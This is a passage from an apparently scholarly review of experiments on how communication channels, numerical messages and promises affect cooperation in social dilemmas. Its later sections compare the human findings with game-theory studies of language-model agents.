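The strongest evidence that faces matter comes from *The Effect of Communication Media on Cooperation* (Brosig, Weimann and Ockenfels, 2003), which reports seven public goods experiments in Germany that differed only in how people could communicate beforehand. Groups of four had ten minutes to communicate and then played ten rounds. A video conference between separate compartments produced as much cooperation as a meeting around a table. An audio conference produced significantly less, and only slightly more than no communication. People who could see each other but not talk cooperated no more than people without any contact.

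Brosig and Weimann found the content remarkably similar in all the treatments where people talked, so what people talked about doesn't explain why the audio groups failed. They attributed successful cooperation to the chance to coordinate behaviour beforehand, but that alone can't explain why the same content worked less well by audio. They speculated that people respond best to talk with a visible face because humans evolved with no other kind.

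That is hard to reconcile with the chat results. A typed message conveys less than a voice call because it lacks tone of voice, yet chat worked almost as well as face-to-face talk, while audio worked hardly better than no communication. Bochet and colleagues suggest that the rooms explain the difference. Their players typed anonymously but sat in one computer lab and could see the 15 other people taking part, while the German players were carefully isolated from each other. David Sally's meta-analysis also found that physical isolation lowers contributions. Another possibility is that four strangers on an audio line can't easily tell who has agreed, whereas a chat window shows the player's letter next to every "yes". Deciding between these explanations would require testing both audio and chat in shared and separate rooms, and nobody has run that experiment.

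If text chat increases cooperation partly because people can see that their partners are real and nearby, the chat experiments overstate the effect of text alone and may overstate its effect between AI agents.

Other experiments suggest that a face or a voice makes the same words more effective. Walther describes one by Babutsidze and co-authors (2021), who gave people the same message as text, audio or video before they decided whether to trust its sender. Video raised trust compared with text, but audio did so only when the message contained a promise. In a bargaining game from 2004, most pairs agreed on an equal split whether they used video or text, but second movers broke the agreement roughly four times as often after text as after video.

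Video doesn't always help, though. Rockmann and Northcraft (2008) used two dilemmas. In one, video matched face-to-face talk and beat text, but in the other it was no better than text. Their video refreshed only every three or four seconds, so this may be weak evidence about modern video calls.

### When online talk catches up

More recent experiments found smaller differences. In *Facebook-to-Facebook* (Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk, 2016), 124 students played ten rounds of a public goods game in silence. They then joined new groups of four, and most of the groups had ten minutes to communicate before all the groups played ten more rounds. The groups that communicated did so in person, in a Facebook group under their real names, or in an anonymous chat box.

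| Channel | Groups | Contribution before, out of 10 | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3.69 | 3.63 |
| Face-to-face | 10 | 3.85 | 9.89 |
| Facebook | 8 | 3.49 | 9.14 |
| Anonymous chat | 7 | 4.97 | 9.22 |

All ten face-to-face groups agreed to contribute everything, as did seven of the eight Facebook groups and six of the seven chat groups. In these 23 groups, everyone contributed everything until the second-to-last round, with only occasional lapses. Once a group had made an agreement, the channel it had used didn't matter much. Average contributions were slightly lower online, probably because of the two groups that never reached an agreement, but the differences between the three channels were not statistically significant.

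Abatayo and colleagues think that young adults have become used to dealing with each other by text. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show it because it included no group of people unused to texting. The game was also easier than the one at Brown. Each token given returned 0.5 to every member instead of 0.4, so the index of conflict K from the first section is one half rather than one third. Nearly everyone gave the maximum, and there were only seven to ten groups per channel, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for face-to-face talk.

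The same researchers got a similar result in their 2020 trust game, with 12 pairs per treatment. After ten minutes of talk in groups of four, senders passed on $9.17 of their $10 if they had met in person, $8.42 if they had used Facebook and $9.83 if they had used anonymous chat. Without communication, they sent $6.17. Receivers returned 59 to 64 percent of what they got after any kind of talk, and 48 percent without it.

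The evidence doesn't support a fixed ranking of face-to-face talk, video, audio and chat. Face-to-face talk was never clearly worse than another channel in these games, and in some it was better. But free-form text that everyone can see often provides most or all of the benefit of face-to-face talk.

### One free message can be enough

In chat and in face-to-face talk, everyone can answer everyone else. *Leading by Words* (Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser, 2009) studied one-way communication instead. One randomly chosen member of each group of four could write a freely worded message to the other three, who couldn't reply. The game was the same as the one played at Brown, except that each player had 25 units per round instead of 10.

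One message from a single writer made a large difference. Groups without messages started at 57 percent of the maximum and ended at 19 percent. With one message before the first round, groups started at 90 percent and were still at 83 percent in round nine. Letting the writer send a message before every round had no significant additional effect.

In another test, people played the game only once, so they had no later rounds to consider. The average contribution rose from 6.9 to 14.6 units out of 25. The test had only 32 people in each condition, and people in the same group had read the same message, so their choices weren't independent. But comparing group averages gave a similar result.

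Most writers proposed a specific contribution and stressed that everyone should give the same. In the groups that cooperated fully after a single message, the writer had usually proposed giving everything and worked out what each person would earn. Explicit promises were rare, and the three readers couldn't promise anything, so mutual promises can't have caused the gain.

This seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that samples with one-way messages cooperated no more than samples without communication. The likely reason is that studies of one-way communication include very different messages. An announcement of what one player intends to do helps the others little, but a paragraph that explains the payoffs and proposes a plan for everybody is more useful, even if nobody can reply.

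Who is speaking also matters. Brosig and Weimann found that letting people only listen to outsiders raised cooperation only slightly. Koukoumelis and colleagues point out that the message writer in their experiment belonged to the group and had money at stake like the other members.

### Why numbers do so little

The numerical messages at Brown had no effect on average contributions, which were 4.68 with them and 4.75 without. Contributions also declined in the same way over the ten rounds. Wilson and Sell (1997) had already found numerical announcements ineffective in a similar game where players could send only one number per round. This looks like what standard theory predicts for cheap talk.

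But Bochet and Putterman (2004), in *Not Just Babble*, went back to the individual messages and found that players took the numbers quite seriously. When players revised their first number, they moved it towards the average of the others' numbers. Players who announced a dollar more gave about 30 cents more. Where punishment was possible, players who gave less than they had announced were punished more than others who had given the same amount.

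The average stayed flat because numerical messages raised contributions in some groups and lowered them in others. The three best groups with numerical messages contributed more than the three best silent groups in nearly every round, and the three worst contributed less than the three worst silent groups. In eight of the ten rounds, contributions varied more, relative to the mean, between groups with numerical messages than between silent groups. Bochet and Putterman couldn't test this difference formally because they had only 11 groups in one condition and 12 in the other, and the rounds depend on each other.

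Lying seems to explain the split. Some players announced high numbers and then gave little. For every dollar by which a group's members undershot their announcements on average in the first four rounds, the group's contributions in rounds five to nine were 95 cents lower. This is only a correlation across 22 groups, half of them with punishment, and a group full of free riders would both lie early and contribute little later. But a broken announcement could plausibly do more harm than silence, because the other players have been fooled as well as exploited.

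Numbers also leave out a lot that players write in a chat. A player who types "10" can't explain why full contribution pays or ask the others for anything. He also can't say that he'll give 10 only if they do too, which is what a conditional cooperator would want to tell them. He can hint at it by lowering his number when someone else's drops, but the others have to guess what he means. And since the instructions at Brown called the numbers "possible" contributions, it wasn't clearly a lie for a player to give less than he had typed.

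Bochet and Putterman tested whether numerical messages would work better if players could also make promises. After exchanging numbers, each player could send either "I promise to contribute", followed by an amount, or a sentence declining to promise. They ran the experiment in 11 groups with punishment and 11 without.

In their introduction and conclusion, they write that promises also raised cooperation without punishment, but their abstract and formal statement of results report no significant effect. The tests support the abstract. Without punishment, contributions with the promise option did not differ significantly from those with numbers alone (p = 0.65) or from those in silence (p = 0.235), and they declined from round to round in much the same way. The experiment therefore does not support the claim that promises work without punishment.

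The promise option did help when players could also punish each other. Contributions and earnings were then both higher than in any of the other five treatments that Bochet and Putterman compared. The evidence for an improvement over the treatment with numbers and punishment but no promises is stronger for earnings (p = 0.023) than for contributions (p = 0.087). Players punished those who broke a promise heavily, apparently more than those who had only given less than their last announced number. Bochet and Putterman think this deterred false promises, so that players could take promises more seriously.

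The experiment was a hard test of promises. The instructions pointed out that the computer would let players enter a different amount, so that they wouldn't think a promise was binding. In every session, people chuckled or raised their eyebrows at that point. Choosing one of two ready-made sentences may also feel less like giving one's word than writing a promise to someone who has just written the same. Adding the word "promise" to a number clearly didn't have the same effect as chat, which raised contributions by more than 3 dollars when no punishment was available.

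### What happens between language-model agents

People's cooperation increases most when they can write freely instead of sending only numbers. Seeing and hearing each other increases it further in some experiments but not in others. Language-model agents ordinarily communicate in text, so the difference between numerical messages and free text is the one that matters for them.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, tested whether it exists for agents. They used GPT-4o (the version from November 2024), Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and each model played against another copy of itself. The pairs played four games:

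- a prisoner's dilemma;
- a stag hunt, with payoffs that make cooperating worthwhile if the partner does so with a probability above two thirds;
- snowdrift, where each player does best by cooperating if the other defects and defecting if the other cooperates;
- harmony, where cooperating is best whatever the other player does.

Before choosing, the two agents sent nothing, wrote a message in English, or sent ten numbers of up to three digits. In one control, the prompt asked the agents for random numbers without mentioning communication. In the other, the software inserted random numbers itself. Each agent was assigned a cooperative or selfish personality and didn't know its partner's. There were 26,880 games in total, some one-shot and some lasting ten rounds.

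Two cooperative agents mostly cooperated whatever the channel, so talk had little room to help them. The interesting cases are the pairs with at least one selfish agent. These are some of the largest differences, with cooperation in the ten-round games measured in the last round:

| Model and game | Personalities | With English messages | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one-shot prisoner's dilemma | both selfish | 14% | 0% in silence |
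| GPT-4o, one-shot stag hunt | one of each | 35% | 52% in silence |
| GPT-4o, ten-round prisoner's dilemma | one of each | 53% | 19% with numbers of any kind |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, one-shot prisoner's dilemma | both selfish | 2% | 53% with decimal numbers sent as messages |
| DeepSeek-V3, one-shot prisoner's dilemma | both selfish | 33% | 74% in all other conditions |
| DeepSeek-V3, ten-round prisoner's dilemma | both selfish | 18% | 96% with numbers of any kind |
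| Mistral Large, ten-round harmony | both selfish | 30% | 0% in all other conditions |

The researchers picked these comparisons because they stood out, so typical differences are smaller. English messages raised cooperation in some of these comparisons, as they do for people, but cut it drastically in others. No type of message was consistently best across the four models, or even across the games for a single model.

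The drop for GPT-4o in the stag hunt shows one way talk can reduce cooperation. In a pair with one cooperative and one selfish agent, cooperation is 50 percent if the cooperative agent always cooperates and the selfish one never does. An average of 35 percent means that the cooperative agent cooperated at most 70 percent of the time. It was probably reacting to what its partner wrote. In an example from the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agent recommends that both players defect, and then defects. A selfish person would have a good reason to recommend cooperation instead. If the agents announce their intentions honestly, a cooperative agent can learn from the messages that its partner is selfish, and may sensibly stop cooperating.

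Numbers affected the agents too. GPT-4o usually sent numbers taken from the payoffs. In snowdrift, for instance, a cooperative agent often sent ten 3s, each player's payoff if both cooperate, and its selfish partner replied with ten 5s, the payoff for exploiting a cooperator. In one-shot games, the receiver's choice depended measurably on the numbers in 21 of 60 testable combinations of model, game, personalities and number format. With inserted random numbers, it did so in 0 of 53. But the numbers had no reliable meaning. In the stag hunt, the same exchange of 4s and 3s preceded cooperation by the cooperative agent in nine games and defection in nine others.

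This resembles Bochet and Putterman's finding that receivers reacted to numbers but cooperation did not reliably increase. The experiments differ, though, because a number at Brown meant a possible contribution, while the agents had to invent a meaning for theirs. A closer test would let agents announce intended contributions in a public goods game.

Some of the results can't be effects of communication. When the software inserted random numbers into the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperation between two cooperative Mistral agents fell to 59 percent, from 95 percent in the other conditions. In the ten-round games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more with any messages than without, and inserted random numbers tended to raise its cooperation more than English did. Extra text in the prompt can evidently change an agent's choice even if it carries no information. An experiment that compares talking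 agents only with silent ones may therefore mistake the effect of extra text for an effect of talk. Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977) used a control in which people talked about something irrelevant, and this control is even more important for agents than for people.

The set-up limits what the experiment can show about the human ranking. Every agent was given a personality, so there is no result for a model without one. The instruction for English messages told agents to stay in character, treat the scenario as real and be convincing. The silent condition had no such instruction, so some of the apparent effect of English could come from reminding selfish agents to be selfish. That reminder can't fully explain the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the instruction for numerical messages also told agents to stay in character, and they cooperated far more with numerical messages than with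 English ones.

The prisoner's dilemma used the textbook story of two arrested suspects, which will have appeared many times in the training data of all four models. In its ten-round version, only the penalty from the last round counted, which is odd for a repeated game. The models are also older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, and GPT-4o was already an outlier in the experiments without talk.

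Even so, the result counts against assuming that the human ranking applies to agents. If free wording helped agents the way it helps people, English should have beaten numbers and silence for most models in most dilemmas, and it didn't. The fairest human comparison for agents is anonymous chat, though agents have the advantage of seeing the whole exchange when they choose, with every message attributed to its sender. So an agent that defects after an agreement hasn't lost track of what the two agreed. Either the agreement didn't change what the agent expected its partner to do, or the agent had no reason of its own to keep to it.

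## Coordination: agreeing on a plan and expecting others to follow it

The simplest explanation for why talk helps is that people use it to agree on a plan and then expect each other to follow it. In the model above, coordination raises $p$, the probability a player assigns to their partner cooperating, but doesn't change $k$, the player's aversion to exploiting a cooperator. Promises raise $k$, because a person who has given their word has a new reason to cooperate.

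If a player intends to defect even though he is certain that his partner will cooperate, coordination can't change his choice, because it can't raise his expectations any further, but making a promise might. Coordination and promises are hard to separate in a real conversation. If one person writes "let's both cooperate" and the other writes "OK", they have a plan, and they may also feel that they have promised something.

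### What a plan can do in a one-shot dilemma

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, exploiting a cooperator is worth only 37 − 24 = 13 to a conditional cooperator whose $k$ is 24. Cooperating with one is worth 30, so he prefers to cooperate. Against a defector, he prefers to defect and get 17 instead of 0. Two such players are in a stag hunt, and if each expects the other to cooperate, neither has a reason to defect.

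But players can't see each other's $k$. Suppose 60 percent of people have a $k$ of 24 and the rest are selfish, with a $k$ of zero. Everyone agrees to cooperate, so players can't tell from the agreement who is selfish. A conditional cooperator can then expect at most 60 percent of partners to cooperate, which is above his threshold of 50 percent, so he cooperates. Talk can therefore raise cooperation from zero to 60 percent. If only 40 percent are conditional cooperators, the agreement fails, because 40 percent is below the threshold and anyone who works this out will defect.

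Coordination can therefore raise cooperation substantially in a one-shot dilemma, but not above the share of players who care about something besides their own payoff. The one-shot test by Koukoumelis and colleagues fits this, since one player's message raised contributions even though its readers couldn't promise anything in return.

### Repeated play turns selfish players into conditional cooperators

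If two players meet repeatedly, a plan can work even when both have a $k$ of zero. Suppose they play the same prisoner's dilemma and there is always a 0.8 chance of another round. They can then expect 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds in total, or four after the current one.

A player can always defect, or he can cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever, a strategy known as grim trigger. Two grim-trigger players each earn 30 in each of five expected rounds, for a total of 150. Someone who always defects against a grim-trigger player earns 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the remaining four, for a total of 105, while the grim-trigger player earns 0 and then four times 17, for a total of 68. Two players who always defect each earn 17 in all five rounds, for a total of 85.

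| Expected earnings | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 150 | 68 |
| Always defect | 105 | 85 |

This is a stag hunt. Cooperating is best against a partner who also plays grim trigger, since 150 is more than 105, and defecting is best against one who always defects, since 85 is more than 68. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If $\pi$ is the probability that the partner plays grim trigger, cooperating pays when

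$$150\pi + 68(1-\pi) > 105\pi + 85(1-\pi), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \pi > \frac{17}{62} \approx 0.27.$$

A selfish player should defect if he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that his partner is cooperative, but cooperate if he thinks the chance is 40 percent. A conversation that raises his estimate from 20 to 40 percent therefore changes his choice without changing his motives. Economists call this equilibrium selection.

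The agreement doesn't prove good intentions, because a player who plans to defect also wants his partner to start by cooperating, which raises his earnings from 85 to 105. But if he expects his partner to believe him and play grim trigger, he can expect to earn 45 more by cooperating than by defecting. The temptation to lie comes mainly from doubt about whether the partner will cooperate, and exchanging messages can reduce that doubt.

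If the chance of another round is $\delta$, lasting cooperation is worth $30/(1-\delta)$ and defecting from the start is worth $37 + 17\delta/(1-\delta)$, so cooperation is an equilibrium only if $\delta$ is at least 0.35. Below that, a selfish player effectively faces a one-shot dilemma.

### What people agree on

The payoffs come from *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2018), a study with 458 participants at the University of Konstanz. Each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each time with a different partner. Some pairs couldn't talk, some could chat for two minutes before the first round, and some could also chat for 40 seconds before every later round.

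Their game was harder than the example above because the computer added noise. Each player's choice was sent to the partner as a signal, which the computer reversed 10 percent of the time, and the partner's payoff depended on the signal. With this noise, players earned on average 35 for defecting against a cooperator, 27 for mutual cooperation, 19 for mutual defection and 3 for cooperating alone. Some pairs learned each other's real choices after every round. Others saw only the signals for both players' choices. In the hardest version, players saw only the signal for their partner's choice, so they didn't know how their own choice had appeared to the partner.

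These are the estimated rates of cooperation in the first round of the last three games, when people had gained some experience:

| What players could observe | No talk | Chat before the first round | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real choices | 38% | 98% | 100% |
| Both signals | 28% | 92% | 97% |
| Only the signal about the partner | 43% | 96% | 98% |

Two minutes of chat raised cooperation from a minority of choices to nearly all of them. The plans were very simple. About half of all participants suggested that both players cooperate, and in almost every pair at least one player suggested it. Fewer than 10 percent suggested mutual defection. Threats of punishment and more complicated plans were even rarer, so most pairs started playing without agreeing on what to do if something went wrong.

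Repeated chat mattered more when players saw noisy signals instead of each other's real choices. With chat only at the start, cooperation fell over 11 rounds by 31 percentage points when players saw both signals, 35 points when they saw one, and 10 points when they saw real choices. With chat before every round, the declines in the same three conditions were 8 points, less than 1 point and zero. In the journal version of the study, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) conclude that talking beforehand is enough for stable cooperation if players can see what their partners do, but that players need to keep talking if they can't.

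Talk also made people more lenient. Among pairs who saw both signals, a player who had cooperated and received a defection signal cooperated again 43 percent of the time without talk, 68 percent with chat at the start and 79 percent with repeated chat. This is sensible if the player believes the partner wants to cooperate, because a defection signal is then more likely to be an error.

Some of this may not be coordination. The researchers didn't ask players what they expected their partners to do, and their coordination category included announcements of a player's own choice, which the partner may have understood as promises. In the groups that could chat only at the start, sending a message in this category was associated with 22 percentage points more first-round cooperation, and sending a friendly or motivating message with 10 points more. Both figures are correlations, and a player who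 already intends to cooperate is probably more likely to write either kind of message.

The theory also fits the results less well when players couldn't talk. The threshold for $\pi$ in this game is 0.40 if players see real choices and about 0.76 if they see only signals. Cooperation without talk should therefore have been much lower with signals, but it didn't differ between the versions. Evidently, people don't calculate these thresholds, or they use strategies other than the two the calculation assumes.

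Threats give better evidence for coordination than promises do, because a threat to punish cheating sets the partner's expectations without promising kindness. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) used a game in which cooperation is an equilibrium if both players understand that cheating will have consequences. Credible threats were the most effective messages, though promises to cooperate also helped. Players limited to a list of messages made no credible threats, even though the list allowed threats of punishment.

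But people can cooperate without explicit threats. In Kagel (2018), *Cooperation through communication*, players could talk freely with their opponents in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, and 95 to 100 percent cooperated in the first round. They talked mostly about how much more they could earn and hardly ever about punishment. Purely selfish players who expect each other to be selfish would defect in every round of such a game, so some players must have had other motives or thought that their opponents might.

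### Why talking again could have undermined the plan

Some economists expected repeated talk to make cooperation harder, because it lets players agree to forgive a defection, which removes the reason not to defect. In the example without noise, suppose one player defects. Under grim trigger, both then earn 17 points a round, although they could start again and earn 30. If they can talk, both gain by agreeing to restart. But a player who foresees this can defect, apologise and restart, which earns him 37 + 0.8 × 150 = 157 points, more than the 150 from cooperating throughout.

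A plan is renegotiation-proof if the players would not want to replace it after a defection. In a plan that Dvorak and Fehrler describe in their appendix, the player who defected must cooperate for one round while the other defects, and then both return to cooperating. In the example, a player who defects earns 37, then 0, then a return to cooperation worth 0.64 × 150 = 96. The total is 133, less than the 150 from continued cooperation. The other player earns 37 in the penalty round and so doesn't want to skip it. The defector does better by accepting the penalty, which is worth 0.8 × 150 = 120, than by defecting again and facing it one round later, which is worth 17 + 0.8 × 120 = 113.

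Laboratory subjects rarely propose such a scheme in advance, but they seem to arrive at something similar. Kagel found that restoring cooperation after an early defection typically required compensating the player it had harmed.

Talk has mostly not weakened punishment, despite fears that it would. In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, repeated chat led to higher average cooperation than chat only at the start, in all three versions of the game. After a first bad signal, players stopped chatting about other things, told each other what they had seen, expressed disappointment and sometimes accused their partner of cheating. They made only slightly more proposals than when things were going well. Cooper and Kühn also found that the chance to renegotiate helped players collude. In Andersson and Wengström's (2012) experiment, however, players used structured messages, and cooperation was slightly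 lower when they could communicate again between two stages. Free conversation may help because people can explain what happened and show annoyance, which makes forgiveness less automatic.

### When cooperation pays too little

If talk works by selecting a cooperative equilibrium, it should help less where there isn't one. *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 312 people in Nottingham. After each round, there was a 7/8 chance of another. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner received 4 points in the high-return version or 3 in the low-return version. The computer reversed each choice with a probability of 1/8, so the partner couldn't tell from the outcome alone whether a defection had been deliberate. In the communication groups, players had to send one of two messages along with each choice, "I chose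 A" (cooperation) or "I chose B" (defection).

Without errors, cooperation would have been an equilibrium in both versions. With errors, at least one of two cooperating players appears to defect in almost a quarter of all rounds, so players using grim trigger soon stop cooperating by accident. Grim trigger is still an equilibrium when returns are high, because cooperation is worth that risk, but not when returns are low.

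| | Silent | With messages | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High returns, first round | 47% | 60% | 0.044 |
| High returns, all rounds | 33% | 44% | 0.012 |
| Low returns, first round | 39% | 28% | 0.063 |
| Low returns, all rounds | 25% | 21% | 0.313 |

Messages clearly helped when returns were high. They certainly didn't help as much when returns were low, but the evidence that they hurt is weak, since the fall in the first round is only marginally significant and the overall fall isn't significant.

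Messages were also more credible at high returns. When a player appeared to defect but claimed to have chosen cooperation, the claim was true in 24 percent of cases at high returns and 8 percent at low returns. Partners cooperated and said so after 33 percent of such claims at high returns and 14 percent at low returns.

Players chose their action and message at the same time, so they made their first choice before hearing from a new partner. The higher first-round cooperation at high returns must therefore come from players' expectations about later messages, perhaps because they thought they could explain an accident. This differs from agreeing on a plan beforehand, although both work through expectations.

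The result goes against the pattern that Jin and colleagues found across studies, where talk helped more when interests conflicted sharply. Their index K, which is lower when interests conflict more, is one third for the high-return version and one fifth for the low-return version, so talk should have helped more at low returns. The restrictions on messages may explain why it didn't. A player who can only report a choice can't propose a plan or explain its benefits, so such messages may need high returns to be effective.

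### Fear of being the only cooperator

Coordination can help only if people who defect when they can't communicate do so because they doubt their partners. Private discussions within teams give some evidence on this. In a draft paper, *Infinitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, Cooper and Kagel (2019) had teams of two play against other teams and recorded how teammates reached their decisions. Teammates could talk and had no reason to hide their motives from each other.

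Teams were less cooperative than individuals at first, but more cooperative with experience. About 65 percent of the teams that began by always defecting did so mainly because they feared cooperating while their opponent defected. The others hadn't considered what they could gain from cooperation. A conversation with the opponent could solve both problems, by reassuring the fearful teams and pointing out the gain to the others. The later version, Cooper and Kagel's *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, also reports that teams learned to cooperate faster and more stably than individuals.

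Cooperation between players can be bad for everyone else. Fonseca and Normann found in 2012 that chat helps sellers fix prices, and customers pay more when the sellers succeed. Real cartels use talk much as the pairs in Konstanz did. Dvorak and Fehrler cite a history of the American sugar-refining cartel, whose members met weekly to adapt their agreement and work out whether anyone had cheated.

### One word in a stag hunt

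In GovSim, an early simulation used to test language-model agents (Piatti et al., 2024), the agents shared a resource such as a fishery and could discuss how much to take. Most models of the time still exhausted the resource. Because the task also required planning over many rounds, they may have failed for reasons other than poor coordination. A stag hunt tests coordination more directly.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, ran a stag hunt with four players. If all four hunt the stag, each earns 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, the hare hunters earn 3 and the stag hunters nothing. An agent that wants only points should hunt the stag if it believes there is more than a 30 percent chance that the other three all will. If the three choose independently, each must be more than about 67 percent likely to hunt the stag. The agents had to maximise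 their own score, and before each choice they could broadcast a single word.

| Group | Stag hunting in silence | With one word |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs from the same model family | 52.2% | 100% |

The four models were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. In cooperative rounds, 73 percent of the messages were the word "stag". According to Madmoun and Lahlou, vaguer words such as "together" worked less well because they did not name an action.

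The coordination account predicts this result for players with a $k$ of zero, and the effect is very large. But some of the gain could come from differences in the prompts other than the opportunity to talk. In the communication version, agents were told to send a message that would help them coordinate with the others, and before choosing they were asked whether the words they had seen signalled an intention to cooperate. In the silent version, they were asked to consider the risk of coordination failure. A control in which agents received the same instructions as in the communication version but saw four meaningless words would show how much of the gain comes from the instructions.

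Communication doesn't always help in a stag hunt either. Buscemi and colleagues found that English messages lowered cooperation when a cooperative GPT-4o agent was paired with a selfish one. Madmoun and Lahlou gave all their agents the same goal and no personality, which made agreement much easier.

### More contributions and lower earnings

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested one-word messages in a ten-round public goods game with punishment. Each of four agents received 20 tokens per round. The common pot was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally, so each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every agent, as in the game at Brown. An agent could then spend one token to take three from another.

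Talk raised average contributions from 48 to 71 percent of the endowment, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens. If punishment had cost nothing, the extra contributions would have raised earnings over ten rounds from about 258 to about 285 tokens per player. Punishment therefore cost each player about 73 tokens without talk and 158 with it.

Madmoun and Lahlou say that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. They don't report who punished whom, so the messages may instead have raised expectations, and agents may then have punished anyone who fell short. Either way, the agents agreed to contribute without agreeing on when to punish. People in the chat groups at Brown did better. When punishment was available, chat raised both their contributions and their earnings.

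When the multiplier was 4.0, cheap talk raised contributions from 55 to 100 percent. But with four players, each contributed token returned exactly one token to the contributor, so the game was no longer a social dilemma. The result shows only that the agents could agree to help each other when it cost them no tokens. Full contribution for ten rounds should earn 800 tokens, but Madmoun and Lahlou report 480 and don't explain whether punishment or a shorter game caused the difference.

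Another part of the study shows that text can also lower agents' expectations of cooperation. Before the game with punishment, some groups played shorter dilemmas, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote lessons from them that were added to the agents' prompts. Many of the lessons were that cooperation soon collapses. One DeepSeek agent concluded that mutual defection would dominate and defected in the first round to avoid being the only cooperator. Cooper and Kagel found the same fear in human teams. Groups with these lessons earned 154 tokens, while groups that played the same earlier games but received bland advice earned 251. Agents' expectations about others seem easy to raise or lower, so talk can help agents coordinate, but that coordination is also easy to disrupt.

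### Steadier choices are not always more cooperative ones

A plan is of little use if the players don't stick to it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) measured how often agents changed their action from one round to the next. The agents ran on four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2). In total, 19,200 pairs each played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, snowdrift or harmony game, with or without a one-sentence message from each agent before every round.

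Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. The switching rate doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, since two agents that always defect switch as rarely as two that always cooperate. In this experiment, cooperation also rose, from 58.6 to 82.1 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and from 70.6 to 89.1 percent in the stag hunt.

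Some of these gains seem to come from messages breaking a habit of alternating rather than from successful coordination. Without messages, 91.5 percent of Qwen agents and 83.2 percent of Granite agents switched between cooperating and defecting after every round. They did so even in the harmony game, where cooperating is best whatever the partner does, so the switching looks more like a mechanical habit than doubt about the partner. An agent that alternates cooperates about half the time, so anything that breaks the habit in favour of cooperation produces a large gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages raised Qwen's cooperation from 44 to 91 percent, but Falcon's only from 70 to 80 percent and Gemma's from 72 to 82 percent. In the stag hunt, where a message should help most, Falcon and Gemma hardly changed because they already cooperated around 90 percent of the time.

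Lorè and colleagues then tested whether the messages' content mattered. They took recorded games, replaced only the latest message and calculated how likely the agent was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Unrelated sentences about grass and the sky reduced it by 7.4 points, but raised it by 8.2 points when the prompt presented them as the partner's message. So Qwen responded both to what the message contained and to who seemed to have sent it. For Falcon, unrelated text reduced switching as much as a real message did, and for Gemma and Granite the latest real message did not reduce switching. Earlier messages may still have mattered, because this test changed only the last one.

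The content of the latest message did affect switching in all four models, though. When the prompt presented the text as the partner's message, agents switched less often after real messages than after the unrelated sentences, by 5 to 21 percentage points. In a further test, the agents read a standard message saying that the partner intended to pursue either mutual benefit or its own score. In every model, the effect of this message on switching depended on what the partner had just done. But these results don't show whether the agents expected their partners to do what they wrote.

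### How little an agent needs, and where coordination fails

The coordination explanation assumes less about an agent than the other explanations do. An agent has to understand which outcome is better for it, recognise a proposal to reach that outcome, and expect others to do what they said they would. In repeated games, it must also respond to what its partner did. It doesn't need guilt, a preference for honesty or concern for its partner. If anything, an instruction to maximise its own points helps, because each agent then knows what the others want.

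The expectation that others will do what they say is the least secure of these requirements, because agents sometimes announce one action and take another. People learn from experience how far they can trust a stranger's word in a given situation, as the different responses in Nottingham show. An agent is easy to exploit if it believes every message, but it can't coordinate if it believes none.

Coordination could probably help current models most in repeated dilemmas. In CoopEval, agents that played repeatedly with the same partner captured 59 percent of the possible gain without communicating. In its prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger earns 10 points against itself and 4 against a partner who always defects, while always defecting earns 7 against grim trigger and 5 against another constant defector. A selfish agent should therefore cooperate if it believes the chance of meeting a grim-trigger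 partner is above one quarter. Some of the missing 41 percent may come from agents that think this chance is lower, and a short exchange of messages could correct that belief. Tewolde and colleagues didn't test this, so we don't yet know whether it works for leading models.

A known last round limits what an agreement can achieve. In Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game, a Qwen agent contributed nothing in the tenth and last round because no further cooperation or punishment could follow. Talking at the start doesn't remove this reason to defect, and agents that think further ahead may stop contributing sooner.

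In a one-shot dilemma between agents that care only about their own points, coordination fails completely. With payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, even a conversation that raises $p$ from zero to one only reduces the advantage of defecting from 17 points to 7. Talk would change the agents' choice only if it gave them a reason to keep an agreement they could profitably break, or convinced them that their partner will choose whatever they choose.

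## Why people keep promises

People often keep an agreement because they promised to, even when they have no other reason to keep it. Someone who has promised a stranger money is much more likely to hand it over, even if the two will never meet again and the stranger can't find out what happened. Researchers disagree about why, and an AI agent would have to meet different conditions for each explanation to apply to it.

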